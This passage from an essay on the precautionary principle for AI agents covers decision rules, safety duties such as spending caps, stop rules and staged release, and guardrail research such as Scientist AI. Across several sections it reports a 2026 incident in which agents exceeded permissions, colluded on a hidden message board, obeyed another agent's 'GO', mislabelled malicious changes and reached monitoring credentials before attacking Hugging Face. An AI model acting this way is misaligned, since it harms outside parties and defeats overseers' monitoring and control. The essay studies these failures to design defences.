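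The two-step rule is also less sensitive than its rivals to a flaw in the staging. Emergent behaviour might stay hidden until everybody has the agent. If staging missed one serious fault in ten, its worst outcome would be −9,900 and its largest regret 9,900, so minimax regret would now favour holding back. The two-step rule weights these misses by how rarely they happen. If there were a fault, staging would lose 1,044 on average (nine-tenths of 60 plus a tenth of 9,900). At a 1% chance of a fault, staging would still be worth about 49, so the two-step rule would still favour it.

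### Ruin and repeated risks

The developer in this example survives a loss of 9,900. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, and his co-authors argued in 2014 that some harms need separate treatment because nobody recovers from them. They call such harms "ruin" and reserve the precautionary principle for damage that could spread through a whole system and never be reversed. Even a small chance of ruin becomes large if people take it repeatedly. If each round carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

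Comparing options one year at a time can hide the advantage of precaution. Suppose a developer releases an agent every year until a disaster ends all releases for good. Full release earns 100 in each good year and has a 1% yearly chance of disaster, while staged release earns 60 and has a 0.1% chance. Full release has higher expected earnings in the first year, 99 against about 60. But if p is the yearly chance of disaster, the expected number of good years before one occurs is (1 − p)/p, which is 99 for full release and 999 for staged release. Over the whole sequence, full release therefore earns 9,900 on average and staged release earns 59,940.

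Expected value can therefore account for ruin if the calculation includes everything that ruin would destroy. Taleb and his co-authors go further and treat ruin as an infinite loss, which no finite benefit can offset. But when every option has some chance of ruin, their rule gives no reason to prefer a safer option to a more dangerous one, because one-thousandth of an infinite loss is as infinite as one-billionth. Stewart describes an alternative by the philosopher Paul Bartha and colleagues, which ranks options first by how well they avoid catastrophe and only then by expected value. This alternative can separate those options, but it would also reject the fast agent however much it saved.

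The argument about ruin doesn't apply to most decisions about agents. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was serious but not ruinous, because Hugging Face survived. A permanent loss of control over widely used systems would be ruinous, and an agent that copied itself across networks faster than anyone could remove it might be too.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

If ruin outweighs everything else, anyone who can describe a ruinous outcome can dictate policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this problem in a 2009 story called "Pascal's Mugging". An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return far more the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger is honest, a promise of £100 trillion has an expected value of £100. The wallet holds only £50, so on this calculation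 Pascal should hand it over.

In *Rules for Robots*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a US free-market think tank, Broughel sees the same reasoning in debates about AI, where some people argue that any sacrifice is justified for a slightly lower chance of human extinction. Broughel would require evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed remedy would work. This defeats the mugger's argument, but it also rules out precaution if "evidence" means waiting until the harm has occurred. Broughel does accept strict controls when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, but this leaves out cases where nobody can say whether the harm is likely.

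Hopster proposes a lower bar, a minimum standard of plausibility that a threat must meet regardless of how much harm it could do. Only after a threat meets this standard does greater harm justify acting on less evidence. Hopster's example of a threat that fails is the fear that 5G phone networks cause terrible diseases. It has no credible scientific basis, so the severity of the diseases gives it no extra weight. The standard needn't be a number. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik would judge plausibility by such things as precedent, analogy and fit with other knowledge.

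This deals with the mugger, who offers nothing except a larger promise. It also sorts many claims about agents. Break-ins at other companies pass easily because they have happened, whereas the idea that an agent for sorting email will end civilisation fails unless someone can explain how. But a plausibility standard leaves three difficulties:

- **Combining evidence:** Hopster discusses a puzzle about how to weigh a probability against the quality of its source. If a crude test puts the chance of a dangerous fault at 1% and a careful one puts it at 0.1%, it isn't obvious which is the more plausible threat.
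- **Splitting risks:** If regulators ignore risks below one in 100,000, a developer could make 1,000 separate releases with a risk of one in a million each. The total risk is about one in 1,000, but every release passes.
- **Threats above the bar:** A threat that barely qualifies can still dominate the calculation if the harm is vast enough. Steel's proportionality then has to limit the response.

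A minimum standard therefore answers the mugging objection for invented threats, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on a threat supported by some evidence, such as a lasting loss of control.

### Weighing two kinds of mistake

The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, keeps every harm finite and compares the cost of wrongly blocking a technology with the cost of wrongly allowing it. The model comes from signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on noisy evidence. It first calculates a ratio:

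(chance it is harmless × cost of wrongly blocking) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing)

A regulator then looks at a test result and asks how much more likely that result would be if the technology were harmful than if it were harmless. If the answer is greater than the ratio, the regulator blocks the technology.

Suppose a regulator must choose between fully releasing an agent and holding it back. Wrongly blocking the agent causes a loss of 100, and wrongly allowing it causes a loss of 9,900. If the chance of a serious fault is 1%, the ratio of the expected loss from blocking to the expected loss from allowing is (0.99 × 100) ÷ (0.01 × 9,900) = 1. If the chance is 0.01%, the ratio is 101, so the regulator would need much stronger evidence of danger before blocking the agent.

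When the ratio is very low, almost any test result leads to the same decision, so the regulator should stop the release at once without waiting for a result. When the ratio is very high, the regulator should let the release proceed. In between, the result could change the decision, so Kaivanto advises waiting and monitoring. In the table, which applies the model to this example, "almost any" means about 99.6% of results, in line with Kaivanto's own illustrations.

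| How often a harmful agent scores as more dangerous than a harmless one | Proceed if the chance of a fault is below | Stop if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (weak tests) | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 76% | 0.04% | 19% |
| 92% (strong tests) | 0.0007% | 94% |

Better tests widen the range in which monitoring makes sense. With useless tests, which score harmful agents higher than harmless ones only half the time, the range disappears. The regulator should then stop if the chance of a fault is above 1% and proceed if it is below, as expected value recommends when those are the only two options. So in this model, poor evidence makes it pointless to wait for more of the same, and the decision depends on the costs and the prior chance of harm. Poor evidence alone doesn't favour caution. This fits the weak form of the principle, but it equally supports letting some technologies go ahead without certainty.

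The prospect of better evidence favours caution when a harm is irreversible. Suppose full release now would bring a gain of 100, but a 0.3% chance of a fault lowers its expected value to 70. If waiting a year reduced the gain to 90 but was sure to reveal any fault, waiting would be worth almost 90. Kaivanto counts the value of such learning as part of the loss from wrongly allowing a technology. The benefit depends entirely on whether the delay would reveal the fault.

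The model also addresses Sunstein's concern about risks on both sides, because the costs of a measure include any new dangers it creates. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Some replacements were toxic in animal tests, and some cost far more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Regulators therefore have to assess one specific measure at a time. If several qualify for immediate action, regulators choose the best one through an ordinary cost-benefit comparison.

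Kaivanto uses the model to explain regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale. These limits keep the possible losses small enough for monitoring to be the right choice. But Kaivanto thinks the approach doesn't work for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses or, therefore, estimate the losses from the two mistakes. The same applies to an agent that can use almost any tool. The approach suits a helpdesk agent with a fixed set of permissions much better.

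Even then, Kaivanto expects interest groups to contest every figure in the model. People who regard the tests as worthless will see no reason to choose the middle option. They will want no restrictions if they mainly fear losing the benefits, or a ban if they mainly fear the harm, even if they all reason consistently.

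## What would precaution require of those who build and deploy agents?

In practice, precaution consists largely of duties to limit the damage an agent might do, such as capping its spending or stopping it when it does something nobody can explain. A company can carry out these duties without knowing how likely the agent is to go wrong, and people who disagree about that likelihood can still agree on the duties.

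Two documents from Singapore cover many of the measures that precaution would require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of an international meeting held in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives companies practical advice with case studies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

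The table lists eight duties that would put the precautionary principle into practice. A duty is ordinary good practice if familiar faults would justify it anyway. It is precautionary if it restricts an agent because evidence of safety is missing.

| Duty | What it involves | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Less freedom for actions that reach far or are hard to undo | Ordinary, but precautionary for untested actions |
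| Safety case | An argument with evidence before the agent gets wider authority | Precautionary |
| Staged release | Small steps, with conditions for moving on fixed in advance | Precautionary |
| Stop rule | No further work of that kind until people understand what happened | Precautionary |
| Group tests | Trials of agents together as well as alone | Ordinary |
| Halting and reversing | Controls that the agent cannot reach | Ordinary |
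| Reporting | Telling outsiders about incidents and near misses | Ordinary for incidents, more precautionary for near misses |
| Review date | A day on which someone must justify each restriction again | A limit on precaution |

Most of the advice in the Singapore documents is ordinary good practice. IMDA defines risk by likelihood and impact, and lets each organisation decide how much residual risk to accept. But some is precautionary. IMDA recommends refusing any new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy, and Casper and Mindermann want wider autonomy to be "earned rather than granted by default".

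The companion report's controls are for agents that malfunction or that somebody misuses or hijacks. The report leaves aside agents that work as engineered but pursue a misaligned goal, which is a large gap. Some of its controls would still help. For example, a spending cap limits the damage whatever the agent's goal, provided the agent can't get round it.

### Permissions that depend on reach and reversibility

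Nobody needs a failure rate to see how far an action reaches or how hard it would be to undo. A company can therefore use these two features to set permissions from the first day. One simple arrangement would be:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Affects one team | The agent acts alone (moving a meeting) | A person approves (deleting old records) |
| Affects outsiders | The agent acts within a cap (refundable hotel bookings) | The agent prepares and a person acts (sending a contract) |

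Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. According to IMDA, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a solution, which an engineer has to approve. Engineers handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes, without the agent. Although IMDA's framework defines risk partly by likelihood, none of the three scores estimates how likely a mistake is.

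The difficulty is deciding what counts as reversible. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but withdrawing access does not undo a leak. If the files are sensitive, the request belongs in a stricter tier.

A company can also limit an agent's reach because nobody has tested the agent beyond a certain point. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, uses software from many vendors, some of which comes with its own agents. By default, MSD keeps each of these agents inside its vendor's own product, since the vendor may not have tested it thoroughly on other platforms. This is precaution in the strict sense, because MSD is responding to missing evidence rather than to a known fault.

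IMDA advises companies to build such limits into the surrounding software where they can, rather than rely on the agent's instructions. An agent told not to make payments might still make one if it has a payment tool, but it can't without the tool.

To decide on the limits, *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a register that lists everything an agent can do and how each ability could cause harm. Its example is a hospital agent that can read patient records but not alter them, and that must ask a clinician before recommending a change of treatment. Emergent behaviour will be missing from any such register, so the default for unlisted actions matters more than the list. An agent that may do whatever the register doesn't forbid is free to take any unlisted action, whereas one that may do only what the register allows has to ask first.

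### A limit on losses that needs no probabilities

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. It can make at most 200 payments an hour of up to £500 each, or £100,000 an hour. If a fault takes two hours to notice, the most it can lose is £200,000. If it takes six minutes, the most is £10,000. In general:

largest loss = payments per hour × largest payment × hours until the agent stops

The company doesn't need to estimate how often faults occur to ask whether it could bear that loss. If a fault still takes two hours to notice, the company could reduce the maximum loss to £10,000 by allowing only ten payments an hour or by capping each payment at £25. It could also hold every payment for two hours before the money leaves. It would then lose nothing if someone noticed the fault within that time, but suppliers would wait longer to be paid.

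The bound depends on someone noticing the fault, and some faults are hard to notice. If the agent overpays every supplier by £1 and works around the clock, it loses about £1.75 million in a year. A fixed budget helps because it takes effect even when nobody has noticed a fault. For example, payments could stop after every £20,000 until a person has checked the accounts and renewed the budget. The bound also depends on how quickly staff can stop the agent once they notice a fault. If they notice within six minutes but take another 24 to find someone who can halt the agent, it can lose up to £50,000.

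The calculation covers one agent and one kind of harm. If 50 companies use the same faulty agent, they could lose £500,000 between them, even if each loses no more than £10,000. The agent might also pay a criminal or reveal bank details, and a supplier who goes unpaid might stop deliveries. An agent with other tools could do damage unrelated to payments.

Finally, agents must not be able to bypass their limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had gained administrator rights over a store they were only supposed to download software from. A payment cap should therefore be set in a system the agent can't change, such as the bank's. As with resilience measures, deciding how much to spend on lowering the bound still requires some idea of how often faults happen.

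### Safety cases and staged release

Suppose the finance team wants to raise the agent's cap from £500 to £5,000 a payment. With a six-minute response, the largest loss would rise from £10,000 to £100,000. A safety case for the change would begin with a claim, for instance that no fault can lose more than £100,000 before the agent stops. It would then break the claim into parts and give evidence for each:

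- The bank enforces both limits. (Evidence: the bank's settings and attempts to exceed them.)
- The agent can't change the limits. (Evidence: tests in which specialists try to make it do so.)
- Staff stop a faulty agent within six minutes. (Evidence: timed drills without warning.)

Someone with no stake in the change then looks for flaws in the argument. They might find that all the drills took place in office hours, and that a drill at three in the morning takes 40 minutes. The largest loss at night would then be about £667,000, so the claim fails, though the company could still raise the cap during the day.

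This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to have more authority, as the strong form of the precautionary principle requires. It also makes the standard clear before the argument starts. But a safety case can address only the failures that the people who write and check it think of. Casper and Mindermann therefore would have outside evaluators help verify, in conditions close to real use, that agents meet the release criteria.

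Releasing an agent in stages provides evidence about its behaviour that reasoning alone cannot provide in advance. Singapore's technology agency, GovTech, began using two coding agents in October 2025. According to IMDA, only GovTech employees could use them at first, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. The second phase extends the agents to other government agencies and then to contractors. IMDA's account describes lessons from the first phase, such as the need for fewer approval requests, but gives no threshold that the agents had to meet before the second phase began.

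Fixing such thresholds in advance makes it harder to lower the standard once people rely on the agent. For the payments agent, the first stage might last four weeks at 20 payments an hour. The agent would move to the next stage if staff stopped it in time in every drill and it paid only approved suppliers. After any unexplained payment, it would restart the stage.

Four such weeks include at most 13,440 payments. If all of them were correct, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 4,480. At the full 200 payments an hour, a failure rate that low could still mean about one faulty payment a day. Passing a stage is therefore a reason to widen the agent's authority a little, but not to remove the cap.

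### Testing agents in groups

Single-agent tests can miss problems that appear only when agents interact. IMDA recommends testing the whole group as well, including how the other agents respond when an attacker takes over one of them. Testers could also give a group a task that would be easier with a forbidden shortcut, and see whether one agent's discovery of the shortcut spreads to the others.

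The number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 1,200 agents, about as many as used OpenAI's message board in July, form 719,400. Testers can't try them all, so it also helps to limit the number of agents. Casper and Mindermann describe limits on how many agents can run at once and how far they can delegate work to other agents. If each agent may start five others and the chain may go three levels deep, one agent can become 156. A limit of 20 agents in total would prevent that, whatever the agents decided to do.

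Deciding what counts as a group is harder. Most of the agents in OpenAI's evaluations were supposed to work alone, so a tester who trusted the design would have had no reason to test them together. A safer rule is to treat agents as a group whenever they share anything they can write to, such as a folder or a calendar. Even this rule can't cover agents from different companies well. Casper and Mindermann point out that commercial secrecy can make it hard to test how such agents interact.

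### Halting and reversing

Casper and Mindermann want people to be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse its actions at any point, without interference from the agent. This requires more than an emergency stop. Their report describes a "containment ladder" from the framework by Khan and colleagues, which starts by slowing the agent's use of tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and ends by shutting it down permanently. Milder steps make people more willing to act on a doubtful alarm, because acting does less harm if the alarm turns out to be false.

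Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. Casper and Mindermann mention a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions into bundles that people can reverse as a unit. If an agent has changed a supplier's address in four systems, reversing the bundle would restore all four. A bundle also shows where it is safe to stop, since stopping the agent after the second change might leave the records in a worse state than letting it finish.

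Both controls have to be out of the agents' reach. Axios reports that on 19 July 2026 OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including login details for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An agent with that access might be able to interfere with the system meant to catch it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Approval to continue should therefore come through a channel that only people can write to.

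### When unexplained behaviour should stop the work

Under the simplest stop rule, work stops when an agent does something nobody can explain, and resumes once someone explains it. A stricter rule would stop work whenever an agent crosses a boundary, for example by reaching a forbidden system or contacting a forbidden agent. Work would resume only after staff had closed the route the agent used and confirmed in a trial that the agents did not find another. The table applies both rules to the warning signs at OpenAI.

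| Warning sign in 2026 | Simple rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: staff see an agent use a message board, and forbidden internet access | Probably stops the work | Stops the work |
| 27 June: staff trace suspicious network activity to agents using the board | Might not stop it, because staff have an explanation | Stops the work |
| 5 July: staff find the package store compromised | Stops the work, perhaps only until they rebuild the store | Stops the work until a trial succeeds |

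In May, either rule would have worked only if the team that saw the message board had a duty to report it and somebody had the authority to act. Stopping one run would not have been enough, because agents in other runs could use the same store. Either rule would also have had to cover training and internal tests, not just products on sale.

The alert of 27 June shows why an explanation isn't enough. Under the simple rule, knowing the cause could have counted as a reason to carry on.

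The trial matters because a repair can fail. When OpenAI rebuilt the store, its security team blocked a known route to administrator rights and removed exposed login details, but agents were back on the internet a day after evaluations resumed. A short trial might have revealed this, but a very small one might have missed it, because the board was useful only if other agents found the messages.

The stricter rule would therefore have stopped the work at least six weeks before the attack. But it is easy to write a rule that catches an incident after reading about it, so it also matters how often the rule would stop work needlessly.

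### False alarms

OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for its monitors, but it reports that cheating on tasks is common and mostly consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites. A rule that stopped work after every unintended action would therefore be too broad, because it would constantly interrupt work. A rule that stopped work after forbidden communication between agents would interrupt work less often, since OpenAI describes secret collaboration between agents during training as rare.

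Even a narrow rule can produce many false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose a developer runs a million tasks a month, and in ten of them an agent crosses a serious boundary. An automated monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags one in 1,000 harmless runs. The monitor therefore raises about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. If each alarm stopped all work for half an hour, and no two stops overlapped, the developer would lose about 500 hours, or 70% of the month.

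A second check changes this a great deal. Suppose each alarm first pauses only the run in question while a separate reviewer looks at it. The reviewer recognises nine in ten real cases and wrongly passes on one in 100 false alarms. About eight real alarms and ten false ones would then stop all work, and the false ones would cost about five hours a month. Real cases would take longer to resolve, perhaps days, but the rule exists to make time for them. The price of the second check is that the developer now misses two real cases in ten instead of one. (These figures are invented and assume that the monitor and the reviewer make independent mistakes.)

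Someone still has to decide what happens while the reviewer is unsure. OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a small reversal of the burden of proof, since the work now stops if they are still unsure.

Better detection alone would not have been enough. OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the work continued after the alert of 27 June, which came two weeks before the break-in.

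It can also be hard to tell whether a stop was needless. In late May the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI. If the company had stopped the runs then, the attack might never have happened, and the stop would have looked like an overreaction. It is fairer to judge each stop by whether it uncovered a real weakness. A developer that recorded this could keep the triggers that lead to useful stops and narrow those that never do.

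### Reports and review dates

OpenAI's staff saw a near miss in May, when agents had crossed a boundary but had not yet harmed an outsider. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they give people more to learn from. A useful report on a near miss would include what the agent was supposed to do, what it did, and how people noticed, but leave out details that would help someone repeat it.

Casper and Mindermann's research priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI and clear ways for staff to raise concerns inside an organisation. Reporting outside the organisation matters because other companies may have the same problem. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also broken into real systems during tests. An earlier report of the near miss at OpenAI might have led them to check for such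 incidents sooner.

Companies have reasons not to disclose incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, for example, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots report many near misses in confidence, with some protection from penalties. AI developers could have similar protection for near misses but not for actual harm, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility for an attack by reporting it.

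Restrictions also need a review date, or they can stay in place out of habit. Dayos says it will reconsider its ban on agents making security changes as safeguards improve, but IMDA's account gives no date. A better policy would set a date, name the person who has to decide, and specify the evidence that would change the decision.

Someone also has to decide what happens if the evidence is still missing on that day. A vendor can wait out a restriction that lapses automatically, while the regulator has no reason to review one that continues automatically. One compromise is to extend the restriction for a fixed period, but only if the regulator publishes its reasons and the vendor has had a fair chance to collect the evidence.

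A fixed review date isn't enough on its own, because an agent can change before then. IMDA recommends that changes such as a new model, a modified tool or a drop in performance trigger a review. A permission that was sensible before the change may then need to be narrowed, even though its scheduled review is a year away.

### Workload and inattentive approval

How much work the eight duties take depends on what the agent can do, though they are a lot for a company that only wants an agent to answer IT requests. Of every 1,000 requests at Dayos, about 600 need no engineer, 300 need an engineer to approve a solution, and 100 need an engineer to do the work. The company still saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old ticketing system, although that figure does not include the engineers' time.

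A company doesn't have to carry out every duty itself. Casper and Mindermann divide most of the work between developers, cloud providers and the organisations that deploy agents. A small company can't test how thousands of copies of a model behave together, but it can set a spending cap. When duties are divided, each party may assume that another has done the checking, so a contract should say who is responsible for each duty.

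Human approval is harder to defend because people stop paying attention. The payments agent can make a payment every 18 seconds, and someone who had to approve each one would soon approve them without reading. Casper and Mindermann report that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, regard this "approval fatigue" as a serious weakness. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it, for instance by making a harmful action look routine in the summary a reviewer sees.

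However, people don't simply stop paying attention as they gain experience. Anthropic found that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. This suggests asking people for fewer approvals and making it easy for them to step in. If 2% of the agent's payments go to new suppliers, a person who approves only those makes at most four decisions an hour.

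The people who approve an agent's actions also need enough information to judge them. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval. That helps when the explanation is accurate, but some agents in the Hugging Face attack gave malicious changes false labels. For important actions, the reviewer should also see a description from a separate system. For a payment, this could be the bank's own record of who will receive the money.

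IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention by measuring how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent makes few mistakes. If one request in 200 is wrong on average, even a perfect reviewer who sees 200 requests a day will have nothing to reject on 37% of days.

The company would learn more by planting some wrong requests among the real ones, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only 10 of 20, approval is a weak safeguard, and the company should lower the agent's cap or delay payments longer. If the reviewer catches 18, approval is worth keeping, but about one wrong request in ten will still get through.

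## Can caution be built into an agent's own choices?

A spending cap limits an agent from outside, and somebody has to think of it beforehand. Researchers have also tried to design agents that hold back by themselves when they can't tell what an action will do. Such an agent would still be cautious in situations its designers never listed, which is where emergent behaviour arises. So far these designs exist mainly as mathematics and small experiments.

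### An agent that plans for the worst

To choose an action, an agent needs a model of how the world will respond, and usually several models fit what it has seen. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, defined an agent that judges every plan by the worst of them. Each model has a weight, which rises when the model predicts events well and falls when it predicts them badly. The agent keeps the heaviest models until their combined weight passes a fraction β, and ignores the rest. At β = 0.95, the ignored models together hold less than 5% of the weight. If V(plan, m) is the average reward that a plan would earn if model m were right, the rule is:

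choose the plan with the highest value of [the minimum of V(plan, m) over the kept models m]

The agent applies maximin to models instead of outcomes. It has a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. Before each action, the agent compares Y, the worst-case value of its best plan, with X, an estimate of the value the mentor would achieve. It lets the mentor act if X > Y + Z, where Z is a random positive margin, or if Y = 0.

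Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody told it to avoid that event. The proof compares the true model with a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Evidence gathered before the event can't distinguish the two, so if β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the second model. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

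The result is attractive because it needs no list of dangers, but it has serious drawbacks. The chance that the agent breaks a precedent is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's starting weight. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% takes a β of 0.99999999, so the agent has to plan around models that are almost certainly false. The theorem also covers good unprecedented events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of blackout might also avoid curing a disease that nobody has cured before. And the guarantee no longer applies to an event once it has happened.

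The design can't run on real computers unless the set of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### A limit on each action's chance of harm

Four years later, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, moved the caution into a guardrail, a separate check that can veto an agent's actions. They compare it to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence, where one member is right but nobody knows which. A vote could go against that member. If the committee acts on its most worried member's estimate instead, it will never underestimate the danger. Some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the guardrail consults only the plausible ones:

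reject the action if [the maximum of P(harm | action, m) over the plausible models m] > C

C is the highest acceptable chance of harm. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones.

Suppose an agent wants to merge two customer databases, and C is 1%. Three models fit the evidence. The first has a weight of 90% and puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, the second has 9% and puts it at 0.5%, and the third has 1% and puts it at 8%.

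| Rule | Models that count | Estimated chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | All three | 0.2% | Allow |
| Worst case, α = 20% | First | 0.1% | Allow |
| Worst case, α = 5% | First and second | 0.5% | Allow |
| Worst case, α = 0.5% | All three | 8% | Reject |

Every row uses the same evidence. The worst-case rule rejects the merger only if α is 1% or lower, because higher values exclude the third model. The pessimistic agent's β has the same effect, excluding the third model at 0.95 and including it at 0.99.

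A mathematical bound helps designers choose α. If α is less than δ times the true model's starting weight, the chance that the guardrail ever excludes the true model is at most δ. Suppose each of the three models started with a weight of one-third. Designers who want to be 95% sure of keeping the true model can set α at 1.5%, and the guardrail allows the merger. Designers who want to be 99% sure need an α below 0.33%, and the guardrail rejects it. The decision therefore depends on how sure the designers want to be. That is a value judgement, as it is for precautionary rules that people apply.

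### Caution against usefulness

A guardrail can become less strict as evidence arrives. Suppose α is 0.5%, and staff test the merger on copies of the databases, where any damage is reversible. Each harmless trial slightly lowers the third model's weight. After nine trials, it has fallen to 0.48%, which is below α, so the guardrail allows the real merger. But an action with an 8% chance of harm would pass nine trials 47% of the time, so the trials alone are weak evidence that the merger is safe. The third model's weight falls below α mainly because it started so low.

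Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail in a simple game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 turns. The agent doesn't know in advance how much reward each action gives, and if any single reward is too high, the game "explodes" and ends. The agent therefore has a reason to choose the most dangerous actions, as a company might when profit conflicts with safety.

Across 10,000 games at each setting, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it allowed nearly everything, and the agent died often. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on the weighted average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

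That is weak support for the worst-case rule, but the test also favoured the average. The researchers drew the true model at random from the same distribution the agent used as its starting weights, so those weights were exactly right. The case for the worst-case rule is strongest when nobody trusts the weights, which this experiment didn't test.

Refusing to act can also be dangerous, as Sunstein's objection to precaution implies, so a cautious agent needs a safe fallback. The pessimistic agent's fallback is its mentor, but that works only if the mentor has time to answer and knows what to do.

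### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, question whether the most capable AI systems should be agents. They argue that a permanent loss of human control would be extremely severe and that its likelihood is very hard to establish, which is "precisely the kind of circumstance" the precautionary principle is meant for. They propose developing a system they call Scientist AI instead, which would explain and predict but pursue no goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use it for research, to help design more powerful AI safely, or as a guardrail for other companies' agents.

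A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proposes two main changes to current training practice that might keep an AI system from acquiring goals. First, the training data would distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Second, training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Suppose a system forecasts that a bank will fail, and worried customers withdraw their money until it does. If training rewarded forecasts that came true after release, it could teach the system to make alarming ones. Training on a fixed set of past data removes that reward.

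The predictor would also check its own answers before release. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the rule uses their logarithms:

withhold the answer if ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld) ≥ a

With a = 0.5, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the difference is 0.69. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 10% to 11%, because the difference is only 0.11, even though this adds ten times as much risk. The rule therefore limits increases in small risks more strictly than increases in large ones, which suits rare catastrophes better than everyday medicine.

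Under the paper's central theorem, the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C (here not the guardrail's limit) is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. But Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

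They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, harm occurs only if the predictor screening a mental-health chatbot's replies wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the mistakes may not be independent, since a predictor that underrates emotional dependence in general could make all 10,000 at once. If one predictor in 1,000 had that flaw, R would be at least one in 1,000.

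LawZero is a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if the claim is right, designers still have to choose how much predicted harm to accept. A perfectly accurate guardrail with a very low limit would block a lot of useful work.

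### What people have built since

LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the project. Its immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that could attach to existing models. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system. LawZero's research page includes experiments on whether existing language models detect changes to their internal activity, but these don't test a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues leave several key assumptions to be tested in future work.

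A more modest design already exists as software. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe RiskGate, which monitors an agent's behaviour over time and applies this rule:

allow the action if S ≥ B + ε

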